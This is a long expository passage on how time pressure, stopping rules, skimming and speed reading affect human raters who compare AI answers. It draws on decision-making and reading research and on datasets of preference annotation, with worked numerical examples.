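Besides guessing, raters who are short of time can weigh the same kinds of evidence but stop at a lower threshold, which makes their preference labels more random. They can also judge by a different rule, such as picking whichever answer looks better organised, which can make the labels consistently wrong.

Suppose a rater scores two AI answers out of ten on three attributes, and gives each attribute a weight:

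| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Presentation | 0.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.6 | 6.1 |

Weighted adding multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. It favours A. The lexicographic rule uses only the most important attribute on which the answers differ. Here that is correctness, so it also favours A. Elimination by aspects sets a minimum score and works through the attributes in order of importance, dropping any answer that falls short, until one is left. If the minimum is 6, B fails on correctness and A wins. If the minimum is 5, both answers pass on correctness and completeness, but A fails on presentation and B wins.

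A hurried rater may start with the most visible attribute instead of the most important one. Headings and length are visible at a glance, while correctness can take minutes to check. A rater who decides based on presentation picks B.

Suppose another rater keeps weighing everything, and the difference between the two totals gives a drift rate of 0.5 towards A. This rater chooses A 88% of the time with a threshold of 2, 73% with a threshold of 1, and 62% with a threshold of 0.5 (calculated from the drift-diffusion model). This rater chooses A at least half the time however low the threshold is, whereas the rater who goes by presentation always picks B.

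### When a simple rule loses little

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten decision rules on thousands of random choices in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, the technical report version of a 1988 article. Each choice had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They measured effort by counting elementary operations, such as reading a score, comparing two scores or multiplying a score by a weight. To simulate time pressure, they stopped each rule after 50, 100 or 150 operations.

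The table gives the accuracy of four rules on a scale where 0 is a random choice and 1 is weighted adding with no limit. The equal-weights rule adds up the scores and ignores the weights.

| Rule | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 operations | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
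| Lexicographic | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With no time limit, the lexicographic rule was nearly as accurate as weighted adding when one attribute mattered much more than the others, and it took 60 operations on average instead of 160. The equal-weights rule did well when the attributes mattered about equally. But when the researchers removed options that were no better than another option on any attribute, the equal-weights rule's accuracy fell to 0.41 with similar weights and 0.27 with unequal ones.

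Weighted adding did badly under the tightest limit because it evaluates each option fully before starting the next, so it ran out of operations before reaching every option. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure it is better to examine all the options briefly than to examine only some of them in depth.

This advantage matters less for raters, who usually compare only two answers. With two options and two attributes, weighted adding needed 28 operations on average, well within the tightest limit, while the lexicographic rule needed 21.

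The simulation also assumes that every score takes equally long to read. For a rater, judging how correct an answer is may take a hundred times as long as seeing how it is laid out, so the rule that looks only at the most important attribute may save little time. A rule that looks only at the most visible attribute is quick but much less accurate. With the weights in the example, deciding on correctness alone would pick the same answer as weighted adding in 80% of pairs, compared with 61% for presentation alone. These figures assume that differences on the three attributes are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If correct answers also tend to be well presented, the figure for presentation would be higher.

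### Speeding up, filtering and changing the rule

Payne and colleagues then watched people choose under time pressure. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among four gambles. Every gamble had four possible outcomes, and the probabilities were the same for all the gambles in a set. Each probability and payoff stayed hidden in a box until the student moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what each person looked at, for how long and in what order. The students could win up to $9.99. They had 15 seconds for half the choices and unlimited time for the other half. In pilot studies, people had taken about 50 seconds without a limit.

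With the 15-second limit, the students sped up, spending 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67. They also filtered the information, opening 17 boxes instead of 35 and spending a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40%, up from 37%).

The evidence that the students changed their rule is weaker. Weighted adding means looking through one gamble at a time, while the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects mean comparing all the gambles on one outcome. Under the time limit, the share of moves between boxes that compared gambles on the same outcome rose only from about 61% to 64%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Making the probabilities more unequal had a much larger effect, raising the share from about 56% to 69% (percentages calculated from the study's search index). The students did spread their time less evenly across the outcomes under the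 limit, which also suggests a simpler rule.

Ten other students did the same task with a 25-second limit. They also sped up, but the evidence that they filtered was marginal, and their search order didn't change. Based on the two experiments, the researchers suggest that people first speed up, then filter, and change their rule only under severe pressure. This is still a hypothesis, because the two limits were tested on different small groups rather than on the same people as their time got shorter.

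With practice, the students became about as accurate with the 15-second limit as without it. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the gamble with the highest expected payoff, their accuracy in the first 20 choices was 0.33 with the limit and 0.63 without it. In the last 20, it was 0.63 and 0.61. This improvement came within a session of 30 to 45 minutes, but the students had only 20 numbers to look at and no text to understand.

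People also simplify when time costs them money. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, had people search for information and then judge which option was better. In some conditions each choice had a time limit, and in others being slow reduced what people could earn. The lexicographic rule predicted their judgments best under high pressure of either kind, while a weighted sum of all the information predicted them best under low pressure. Pay per label creates the same kind of cost, so it could change how raters judge even without a time limit.

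Asking for accuracy may not solve this problem. In *When time is money*, people generally adapted well when delay reduced their payoff. But under this pressure, their expected payoffs were lower when the goal was to be accurate than when it was to save effort.

### One process or several rules

A change in the evidence threshold can look like a switch to a different rule. Lee and Cummins (2004), in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, treat two strategies as one sequential-sampling process with different thresholds. Take-the-best, a lexicographic rule for yes-or-no evidence, stops as soon as it finds any evidence that favours one option, while the so-called rational strategy stops only after considering all the evidence.

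For example, an investor might consult three experts about two shares, starting with the most reliable. The first expert is right 75% of the time and recommends share A. The other two are each right 70% of the time and recommend share B. If the experts' errors are independent, the first opinion adds 1.10 to the logarithm of the odds for A, and each of the others subtracts 0.85. An investor with a threshold of 1 stops after the first expert and buys A. An investor with a threshold of 2 hears all three without reaching it, ends at −0.60, and buys B. Both investors use the same rule with different thresholds, although their choices could suggest two different rules.

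Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993, adds changes in attention. At any moment the person compares the options on one attribute, adds the difference to a running total, and then moves on to another attribute. If each attribute gets a share of attention equal to its weight, the average drift in the example of the two AI answers is

$$0.5\times(8-5)+0.3\times(6-6)+0.2\times(4-9)=0.5$$

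This is the difference between the weighted totals, so a person with enough time behaves much like someone who uses weighted adding. When time is short, the choice depends heavily on which attribute the person considers first.

A simplified version shows how this could affect a hurried rater. Suppose that the rater notices only presentation for the first unit of time. B leads by 5 points on presentation, which has a weight of 0.2, so the drift rate is 1 towards B. After that the rater weighs all three attributes, and the drift rate is 0.5 towards A. In a diffusion model with noise of 1, a rater forced by a time limit to choose whichever answer is ahead chooses A 16% of the time after one unit, 50% after three and 84% after nine. Hurrying reverses the preference and does the same harm to the labels as switching rules would, even though the rater never decides to judge by presentation.

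Choices alone may not distinguish the two explanations, but an experimenter could vary the seriousness of the error in answer B and keep its layout the same. A more serious error would not change how often raters chose B if they judged only by presentation, but they would choose it less often if they gathered evidence about everything and had read far enough to find the error. Recording what they read would show whether they had reached it. Response times would also help, because in an accumulation model a larger difference between the answers speeds up the choice, while under the lexicographic rule the time depends on how many attributes the rater checks before finding a difference.

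Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, analysed choices, response times and confidence together. They had 128 people each make 60 choices between two shares, using favourable or unfavourable predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on screen. They asked half to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other half to reflect and take their time. The quick group took 5.6 seconds per choice and made the statistically correct choice 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for the reflective group.

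The mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. The lexicographic rule fitted best for only about 10% of each group. For 59% of participants overall, the best fit was a network model in which the pieces of evidence and the options strengthen or weaken one another until one option is clearly ahead. People decided faster when the evidence pointed more clearly one way, whereas a rule that works through all four predictions in turn would take equally long each time. But nobody faced a deadline, and even the quick group had enough time to look at eight plus or minus signs, so the study doesn't rule out a change of rule under severe pressure.

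In *Time pressure affects response precision but not psychological similarity in inferences from multiple features*, Seitz, Rieskamp and Jarecki (2023) also found no change of rule. Time pressure made people's responses less precise but didn't change how they compared the items' features. This is evidence against the idea that people always simplify under pressure, but the task involved judging similarity, and people may behave differently when they choose between options.

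### Length and polish in judgments of AI answers

Raters often prefer longer answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which evaluated AI answers in several languages, found that human judges slightly favoured the longer of two answers. The preference grew with the difference in length, but weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 736 clinicians who made 26,804 comparisons of answers to medical questions. The preferred answers were longer on average. The researchers tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.59, slightly above accuracy and harmlessness at 0.55.

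These results don't show that the clinicians were hurrying or had stopped caring about accuracy. The study didn't analyse how long they took. Completeness is also part of the quality of a medical answer, which may need to be long to cover the warning signs. The clinicians rated the answer they chose as less accurate than the other in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 37% they rated the two as equally accurate, so a careful rater who puts accuracy first would have to choose between them on something else, such as clarity. But the same clinicians gave both the ratings and the preferences, so liking an answer may have led them to rate it as more accurate.

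Longer text doesn't always make errors harder to notice. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge whether AI solutions to reasoning problems were correct. People had an estimated 25% chance of identifying a wrong solution as wrong if it was short, 54% if it was of medium length, and 31% if it was long. Only seven of the 15 solutions were wrong, so each length had two or three wrong solutions on average, and one unusually easy error could have produced the higher rate for medium-length solutions. The longest solution had 150 words, and the researchers did not vary the time available.

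In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges decided at their own pace which of two texts a human had written. The writers had worked under two conditions. Judges who answered within 10.6 seconds chose texts from the two conditions almost equally often, while slower judges chose texts from one condition more often. The quick judges may have been guessing, or relying on a visible feature that was equally common in both.

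A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave judges of AI text different amounts of time and measured how much they relied on length, confident wording or formatting. The closest was *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), in which people evaluated sources with or without help from a language model. Those with more time were better at judging whether a source was relevant and trustworthy and what position it took. However, participants did not compare AI answers, and both explanations predict better judgment with more time.

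A company could test whether time pressure makes its own raters favor longer answers by randomly assigning time limits and giving them some pairs in which the longer answer contains a factual error and others in which the shorter one does. If shorter limits only made raters less consistent, they would choose the correct answer less often in both kinds of pair, but still at least half the time. If hurried raters relied on length, they would usually choose the wrong answer when it was longer, and become more accurate when the correct answer was longer. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 40% from 50% would take about 200 independent labels.

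If raters turn out to rely on length, the company might ask them to score each attribute separately, which makes them do something like weighted adding. But *JudgmentBench* found that this kind of scoring worked worse than direct comparison, and notes that a rater's overall impression can influence the scores for individual criteria. A polished answer might therefore get extra marks for correctness too. Making correctness quicker to judge may work better, for instance by highlighting the facts on which the two answers disagree, so that a hurried rater sees the most important difference as soon as the formatting.

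## When a reader leaves a document unfinished

Hurried raters can miss an error even if they don't judge by length or polish, because they may stop before the paragraph that contains it. In the drift-diffusion model, people stop when the evidence supports one answer strongly enough. In research on how people search for information, the decision to stop depends instead on whether the next few lines are worth the time it takes to read them.

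### The rule for leaving a text

Information foraging theory borrows from ecologists' models of how animals look for food. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, assume that people try to gain valuable information as fast as they can. The theory treats a text as a patch of food, such as a berry bush, and moving to another text takes time. Headings, link labels and opening sentences are cues, called information scent, that help readers guess what lies ahead.

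Readers usually gain less from each extra minute with the same text. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, suggest that this is because later paragraphs partly repeat earlier ones and writers tend to put important points first.

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch of this kind. It should go when its current rate of gain has fallen to the best average rate it can achieve overall, counting the time it spends moving between patches. Suppose that a reader has gained a share $1-e^{-t/60}$ of a text's value after $t$ seconds, and needs $m$ seconds to reach the next text. The best moment to leave is when

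$$\frac{1}{60}\,e^{-t/60}=\frac{1-e^{-t/60}}{t+m}$$

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the average rate. The table gives the solutions for two values of $m$ (calculated from the formula):

| Time to reach the next text | Time spent reading | Share of value gained | Rate of gain when leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 32 seconds | 41% | 0.98% per second |
| 60 seconds | 69 seconds | 68% | 0.53% per second |

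When the next text is harder to reach, the reader should take in more of the current one. Similarly, Duggan and Payne found in an earlier experiment that people who had to click a button to see a page of instructions read more of it at a time than people who could see the instructions throughout.

The rule also implies that readers should skip some texts entirely. If most texts follow the first row of the table, a text with half as much to offer starts at 0.83% per second, already below the average of 0.98%. A reader who can tell this from the title shouldn't open it.

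Leaving a document early makes sense only if the reader's rate of gain falls. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) gives the example of a list of document titles. If relevant titles are scattered at random, the reader finds them at a steady rate and has no reason to leave partway through the list. If the most relevant titles come first, the rate falls and the reader should leave sooner.

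People tend to follow the rule roughly but leave too late. In *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour*, Wolpe, Scott and colleagues (2025) had 350 adults play an online game in which each patch gave smaller rewards the longer they stayed. The best time to leave ranged from 2 to 7.5 seconds across four conditions. People stayed longest where they should have, but on average they stayed 1.6 to 2.6 seconds too long in every condition. Older adults overstayed more than younger ones. The game involved no reading, so the study tests the rule but not how people apply it to text.

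The rule fits raters less well than people browsing the web. It assumes an endless supply of texts that are each useful separately, but a rater has to know something about both answers before either is useful. It is therefore better to treat the pair as the patch, rather than the single answer. The rule also maximises information per hour across all pairs, while a company may care more about getting each label right.

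A rater who follows the foraging rule may also stop at a different point from one who waits for a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose two answers seem equally good after five paragraphs each, and the last two paragraphs added nothing new. A rater with a fixed threshold reads on because the evidence is still balanced, while one who follows the foraging rule picks an answer and moves on because reading is no longer adding information. A threshold that falls over time can also lead a rater to choose at this point.

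### How readers divide limited time

In 2007 Reader and Payne gave people four online texts about the human heart, ranging from a children's book to a medical textbook and each about 1,500 words long. People had either 7 or 15 minutes to learn what they could, which wasn't enough time to read everything thoroughly. The researchers distinguished two strategies, sampling and satisficing. A reader who samples looks briefly at every text, compares them and then studies the best. A reader who satisfices starts on one text, continues until the gain drops below some threshold, and then moves on without comparing the texts.

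Satisficing was much more common than sampling. People who knew more about the heart spent more time on the harder texts, even though they could judge the difficulty only from the content. When a second experiment added an outline of each text, sampling became the most common strategy, but people learned no more than before.

Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, again found that satisficing was the most common method. In their first experiment, 64 students prepared for a multiple-choice test. Those with 15 minutes spent a larger share of their time on easier texts than those with at least 30. The second group could continue for up to 45 minutes but stopped after 31.2 on average, even though the test would be difficult.

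Duggan and Payne studied how people move through a single document. In each of four experiments, 32 students had just over five minutes, about half the time they needed, with a text of about 3,000 words adapted from *Scientific American* and divided into 11 pages. Each student skimmed one text and read steadily through a fixed half of another, then took a memory test on each. In the first experiment, skimmers opened about nine pages on average, and 31 of the 32 went through the pages in order, apart from return visits.

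In the second experiment, which used an eye tracker, skimmers spent more time per word on the first half of each paragraph than on the second. They also spent more time on paragraphs near the top of a page and on earlier pages. Duggan and Payne conclude that skimmers read until the gain falls below a criterion and then jump ahead, usually to the next paragraph.

The preference for early pages is weak evidence for this. Students told to read steadily also spent less time on later pages, perhaps because they ran out of time. The preference for the first halves of paragraphs is harder to explain by a lack of time, but it could come from a habit of reading a sentence or two and moving on, whatever those sentences contain.

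Duggan and Payne (2011), in *Skim reading by satisficing*, reanalysed the eye movements and found that readers had focused on the most important information, which improved their memory of the text. This is better evidence that people respond to content. The original experiment had equal numbers of important and unimportant test sentences in the first and second halves of paragraphs, so a habit of reading beginnings wouldn't by itself favour the important ones.

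Readers may not need to calculate a rate of gain to behave like this. In *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, Payne, Duggan and Neth had people make words from two sets of letters and switch between the sets whenever they liked. People spent more time on the set that yielded more words. Most of their switches fit a simple rule in which a person becomes more willing to stay with each new word and less willing with each moment that passes without one.

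A reader could use the same rule. Suppose they start with 10 seconds of patience, and each useful point adds 8 seconds. They leave a text with no useful points after 10 seconds and one with three after 34, as long as each point comes before their patience runs out. But the rule would also make a rater leave during a dull stretch of routine advice, even if the next sentence recommended a dangerous dose.

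### Stopping partway through a comparison

López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire, in *Continue or Stop Reading?*, studied a task closer to a rater's. They showed 22 people a topic, such as mountain tourism, and two paragraphs of about 30 words each, and asked which fitted the topic better. The chosen paragraph stayed on the screen and a new one replaced the other. An eye tracker recorded which words people had read when they left a paragraph.

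The researchers used a statistical measure of word meaning to estimate how well the words read so far in each paragraph matched the topic. When people already had a well-matched paragraph in mind, they stopped reading a new one early only if the difference in match was large. In the model, the required difference fell from 0.86 after 10 fixations (brief pauses of the eye) to 0.42 after 15.

This looks like a falling threshold, but the paragraphs were so short that people may have just been reaching the end. In the researchers' formula, the required difference reaches zero after about 20 fixations, which is roughly how many a 30-word paragraph takes, since readers typically skip about a third of words. The model's predictions were also imprecise, missing the actual stopping point by 6.6 fixations on average, compared with 11.5 for the best random rule.

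### What raters skip and reread

*Tracing How Annotators Think* describes PreferRead, a dataset that records how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of AI answers. Each person judged ten pairs, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred, and people moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. They were instructed to read the prompt and both answers carefully. Together, a prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words.

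Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected (about 17% of the average rejected answer) and 15.6 in the one they chose (about 11% of the average chosen answer). Skipping was rare at the start of an answer and became more common towards the end, especially in rejected answers. These counts don't include every word that raters passed over quickly, because they paused for at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words.

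The researchers suggest that raters often recognise the worse answer early and read less of it. But raters also went back to their chosen answer more often, and may then have read words they had skipped the first time. A rater who stops reading an answer early could also miss its good points and reject it for that reason. Recording when raters skipped each word, and asking them which answer they preferred at that moment, would help to separate these explanations.

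In 54% of trials, raters left the prompt or an answer and later returned to it for at least a second. They reread the chosen answer in 38% of trials, the rejected one in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, which suggests a final check. Rereading was no more common when the two answers were similar in meaning. This doesn't contradict the drift-diffusion model, because two answers can be similar in meaning and still differ in quality, for instance if only one gets a date right.

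### Reading habits and agreement

Agreement between raters was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Raters who agreed with each other reread more often. Looping, or going back and forth between the two answers, occurred in about 18% of trials. Raters who disagreed looped more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

Rereading was associated with agreement and looping with disagreement, even though both involve returning to a section. A rater who returns once to the chosen answer may be confirming a clear preference, while one who returns repeatedly to both answers may be facing a difficult choice. Slow reading fits the same explanation, because a low drift rate makes raters both slower and less consistent.

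The differences are small and probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The analysis of reading speed treated each pair of raters as independent of the others, but each person belonged to as many as 20 pairs.

Raters who agreed covered an average of 58% of the text, and those who disagreed covered 57%, so coverage did not predict agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality, but raters can also agree because they all missed the same thing.

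Suppose answer A reads better than answer B but has a serious fault in its last paragraph, which makes B the right choice. Raters who reach the fault always choose B, and raters who stop before it choose A 90% of the time. The table shows what happens as more raters read to the end (calculated from these assumptions):

| Raters who reach the fault | Correct choices | Chance that two raters agree |
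|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 51% |
| 80% | 82% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

When no rater reads far enough to reach the fault, two raters agree as often as they would if about nine in ten did. If the share who reach it rises from none to half, the labels become much more accurate, but raters agree much less often. A company that judges its raters by agreement could therefore penalize the few who finish reading.

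The study's design also limits what it can show about skipping. The researchers left out the longest 10% of items, which left a maximum length of 825 words, including the prompt. They also excluded the 1.9% of trials in which people read less than a tenth of the words, so the data don't include the most extreme skipping.

The mouse tracking may have changed how people read. In a pilot study, 7 of the 68 people who answered a survey complained that it slowed them down. By the foraging formula above, if a move takes 10 seconds, reading 25% more slowly would lower the share of value at which a person should leave from 41% to 38%. The blur also hid headings, numbers and lists further down, which a rater could normally spot at a glance and decide to read.

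In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) avoided the blur by using an eye tracker. They recorded 24 people judging pairs of AI answers to 360 prompts, and also found that people read preferred and rejected answers differently. The difference in PreferRead is therefore less likely to come only from the mouse. But the researchers selected answers that fitted on the screen and had people rate each one before choosing between them, which may have encouraged fuller reading.

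### Spread-out quality and late faults

Whether stopping early does harm depends on where the important differences are. Clarity, tone and organisation usually show throughout an answer, so the first half is a good guide to the rest.

For example, suppose two answers have ten paragraphs each. The difference in quality between matching paragraphs is the sum of a constant difference between the answers and a random difference that varies by paragraph. If both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a rater who reads only the first five paragraphs of each answer makes the same choice as one who reads everything in 91% of pairs. Reading five paragraphs also gives 96% of the improvement over a random choice that reading everything would give, because the two raters disagree mostly when the answers are nearly equal. Reading three gives 91%. All these figures are calculated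 from the assumptions above.

A rater who stops early can miss a single serious fault. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of ten paragraphs, a rater who reads only the first five finds it half the time. When it is in a later paragraph, the first five may give no hint of it. One such fault, such as a wrong dose, can matter more than every difference in style.

When a rater's rate of gain falls, the remaining paragraphs will probably add little about clarity or tone, but a fault can still appear after several paragraphs that add nothing new. Duggan and Payne make a similar point about skimming. They expect it to work only if a section that begins well is more likely to contain something important, and to fail if important facts are spread evenly or at random.

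*Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, to encourage them to finish. This would make each pair take longer. A company could first check whether its raters miss late errors more often by planting the same error early in some copies of an answer and late in others, and giving each rater only one version. If raters chose correctly 80% of the time with the early error and 60% with the late one, about 80 independent labels for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference (by the usual formula for comparing two proportions).

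## What skimming and speed reading cost in comprehension

A rater can look at every paragraph of an answer and still miss an error by reading too fast to notice it. Careful readers read nearly every sentence and go back when something doesn't fit. Skimming means reading some parts and skipping the rest. Speed reading is a trained technique, and its promoters claim it lets people read everything much faster and understand it just as well.

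### What limits reading speed

Readers' eyes stop for 200 to 300 milliseconds at a time, then jump ahead seven to nine characters. They pick up useful information only during the stops, which are called fixations. *Eye Movements in Reading*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, explains that sharp vision covers only a small area around the point where the eyes are looking. Readers kept their normal speed when they could see just four characters to the left of that point and 14 to the right, but slowed to 12 words a minute when experimenters hid the central seven characters.

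Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, roughly calculates how fast the eyes can take in text. Four fixations a second, with seven letters clearly visible in each, make 1,680 letters a minute. If words average five letters plus a space, that is 280 words a minute.

Some apps try to avoid this limit by flashing words one at a time in the same place, so the eyes don't have to move. In a 1992 experiment by Rubin and Turano, six of nine people read paragraphs of about 100 words this way at 1,652 words a minute and still answered at least three of four questions correctly. But when Benedetto and colleagues had people read a chapter of an Orwell novel this way for more than 20 minutes, with a pause button, they averaged only about 200 words a minute. They also understood less than people who read the chapter in a book.

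Readers also have to recognise each word, work out how the sentence fits together and connect it with what came before. In 1983 Masson found that people understood less from flashed words than from ordinary skimming at 600 words a minute, but the difference disappeared when he added pauses at the ends of sentences. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people read at about the speed at which they listen most efficiently, which suggests that reading speed depends more on understanding language than on moving the eyes.

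### How long two answers take

Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. Two 600-word answers therefore take about five minutes to read once at the average speed, four minutes at 300 words a minute and nearly seven at 175. These times don't include reading the prompt, looking anything up or going back to compare the answers.

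Harder text takes longer to read. In a 1978 study by Britton and colleagues, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. At the slower rate, reading the two answers would take more than six and a half minutes. People also read more slowly in a second language.

Looking for faults can slow reading further, and Brysbaert left proofreading studies out of the average. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, each paragraph of about 52 words contained a word near the end that didn't belong, and students had to mark it. They averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130, reading 1,200 words would take more than nine minutes. On a similar test with much easier paragraphs, students read about 309 words a minute. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected to the harder tests because people traded speed against accuracy on them, but that trade-off makes the tests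 more like a verifier's work.

Spending a long time on a text doesn't guarantee careful reading. Feng, D'Mello and Graesser (2013) interrupted people now and then as they read test passages one sentence at a time. With difficult passages, people said their minds had been wandering 42% of the time. They had spent almost a second longer on the sentences where their minds wandered, and were less likely to answer a question about them correctly. In another study, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory and 69 minutes at home, but did equally well on a quiz. The comparison isn't perfect, because the home group timed themselves and took the quiz later. Still, raters who work at home may well record some reading time that adds nothing to their judgment.

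### Trained speed readers

Just, Carpenter and Masson (1982) recorded the eye movements of trained speed readers, ordinary readers told to skim, and ordinary readers told to read normally. The normal readers read about 250 words a minute. The speed readers and the skimmers both read 600 to 700, fast enough to get through two 600-word answers in about two minutes. Both fast groups did very poorly on questions that required detailed knowledge of the text. According to the Pittsburgh notes, the speed readers' eyes also moved much like the skimmers', stopping at fewer places than the normal readers' did, so the training seems to have taught people to skim.

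Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on reading in *So much to read, so little time* and concluded that people who double or triple their reading speed are unlikely to understand a text as well as before. Smaller increases may reduce comprehension less. Brysbaert describes experiments from the 1970s in which rewards made people read faster with little loss of comprehension, although they started at ordinary speeds of roughly 190 to 265 words a minute.

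People who naturally read fast tend to understand a text as well as slower readers or slightly better, partly because people with reading difficulties are both slow and inaccurate. Jackson and McClelland (1975) found six students who read a long passage at over 450 words a minute and understood it as well as six who read at 200 to 300. But in a later study, their fast readers made more errors on laboratory tasks, which suggests they were also less cautious.

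The annotator who read pairs of stories at over 550 words a minute could be one of these unusually able readers. The researchers attributed the speed to professional training in rapid reading, but the evidence about speed readers suggests that such training is a poor reason to trust the labels. The annotator's answers to questions about details in the stories would be a better reason.

### Gist and detail

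Duggan and Payne describe four experiments from 1982 in which Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, then judge whether statements agreed with what they had read. Some statements concerned points that a separate group of readers had rated important, some concerned points rated unimportant, and others required an inference from the text. Faster reading lowered $d'$, the measure of how well people told true statements from false ones, by about the same amount for all three types. This goes against the common belief that skimming preserves the gist of a text and loses only the details.

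Later studies found much the same. Dyson and Haselgrove (2000) had people read texts of about 500 words at their normal speed or roughly twice as fast. Reading faster reduced their memory for both general information and specific details, but they remembered general information better at both speeds.

Duggan and Payne point out a weakness in this evidence. People begin with better scores on important points, so the size of the loss depends on the scale used to measure it. In Masson's first experiment, normal readers of stories had a $d'$ of about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones. If faster reading lowered both by 0.8, a person with no bias towards "true" or "false" would fall from 86% to 76% accuracy on the important statements and from 82% to 69% on the unimportant ones (calculated from the definition of $d'$). The loss is equal in $d'$ but slightly larger for details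 in percentage points. The experiments therefore show that hurrying harms memory for the main points, but not whether it harms memory for details more.

Masson found one sign that skimmers treat important points differently. Faster reading made people slower to judge unimportant statements but not important ones. He suggested that skimmers couldn't visually pick out the important passages but thought more about them after reading them.

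Duggan and Payne's experiments compared skimming a whole text with reading half of it properly. In the first, students remembered important points better after skimming than after reading the first or second half, but did no better on unimportant details or inferences. In the second, the half they read was made up of part of every paragraph, and skimming had no reliable advantage. In further experiments with texts laid out like websites, the benefit of skimming depended on how easily people could move between pages.

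Skimming therefore helps readers get the main points when a document is easy to move around in and too long to read in the time available. In these experiments, the alternative to skimming was leaving half the text unread, so the results don't support skimming when a rater has time to finish both answers.

In the first experiment, skimmers were also more inclined to call statements true, including false ones. Duggan and Payne had seen a similar bias in a pilot study, *How much do we understand when skim reading?* (2006). Part of the difference may come from the half-text condition, where students could have rejected statements just because the statements were about pages they hadn't seen. In the second experiment, where everyone saw part of every paragraph, the bias did not differ reliably between conditions. If skimming does make people more likely to accept statements as true, a verifier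 who skims might wrongly remember that an answer included a necessary warning.

### Going back over the text

Between 10 and 15% of readers' eye movements go backwards. In *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014) tested whether these movements matter by masking each word once the reader's eyes had moved past it. Readers could still see what lay ahead and go at their own pace, but they couldn't reread anything. They understood less than when they read normally. According to a summary from UC San Diego, where the researchers worked, this happened with straightforward sentences as well as ambiguous ones. Apps that flash one word at a time also prevent rereading, which may be one reason people understand less when they use them.

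How much people reread depends on why they are reading. In *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior* (2018), Weiss, Kretzschmar and colleagues found that asking for a deeper understanding changed how people reread a text but not how they read it the first time. If raters behave the same way, harder questions about the answers would mainly make them reread more often. A platform that hid the first answer while showing the second would make that harder.

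Rereading seems especially useful for noticing contradictions. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, people looked back more often at sentences that conflicted with something elsewhere in the text. Some people noticed far more of the conflicts than others, even though everyone was free to reread.

People can still connect some sentences when they read fast. Chen (1986), in *Effects of reading span and textual coherence on rapid-sequential reading*, presented texts at 300 or 600 words a minute, with the sentences in order or scrambled. People remembered both the meaning and the wording less well at 600. But at both speeds they remembered more of the meaning when the sentences were in order, so even at 600 they were using the links between sentences. A skimmer may therefore notice that two neighbouring sentences disagree, but has less chance of connecting a claim in the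 second paragraph with one in the ninth.

### What a rater who skims can judge

Suppose that a rater gets through two answers at 600 words a minute by reading some passages at 238 and skipping the rest. The rater then reads about 40% of the text. The table gives the chance of seeing different things, assuming that each passage has the same 40% chance of being read, independently of the others (calculated from these assumptions):

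| What the rater needs to see | Chance |
|---|---|
| A feature that appears in five passages, at least once | 92% |
| A wrong figure that appears once | 40% |
| Both of two passages that contradict each other | 16% |

Like a rater who stops early, a skimmer can usually judge a text's topic and tone. But a skimmer may miss an important point that the writer makes only once. This could explain why people believe that skimming preserves the gist, even though Masson found that it harmed memory for important statements.

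These figures are an inference from how skimming works, since none of the reading experiments described here tested people who rate AI answers. The real chances of catching an error could be higher if raters look for numbers and other risky claims, or lower because raters can see an error without recognising it, as when a wrong number looks plausible to someone who doesn't know the right one.

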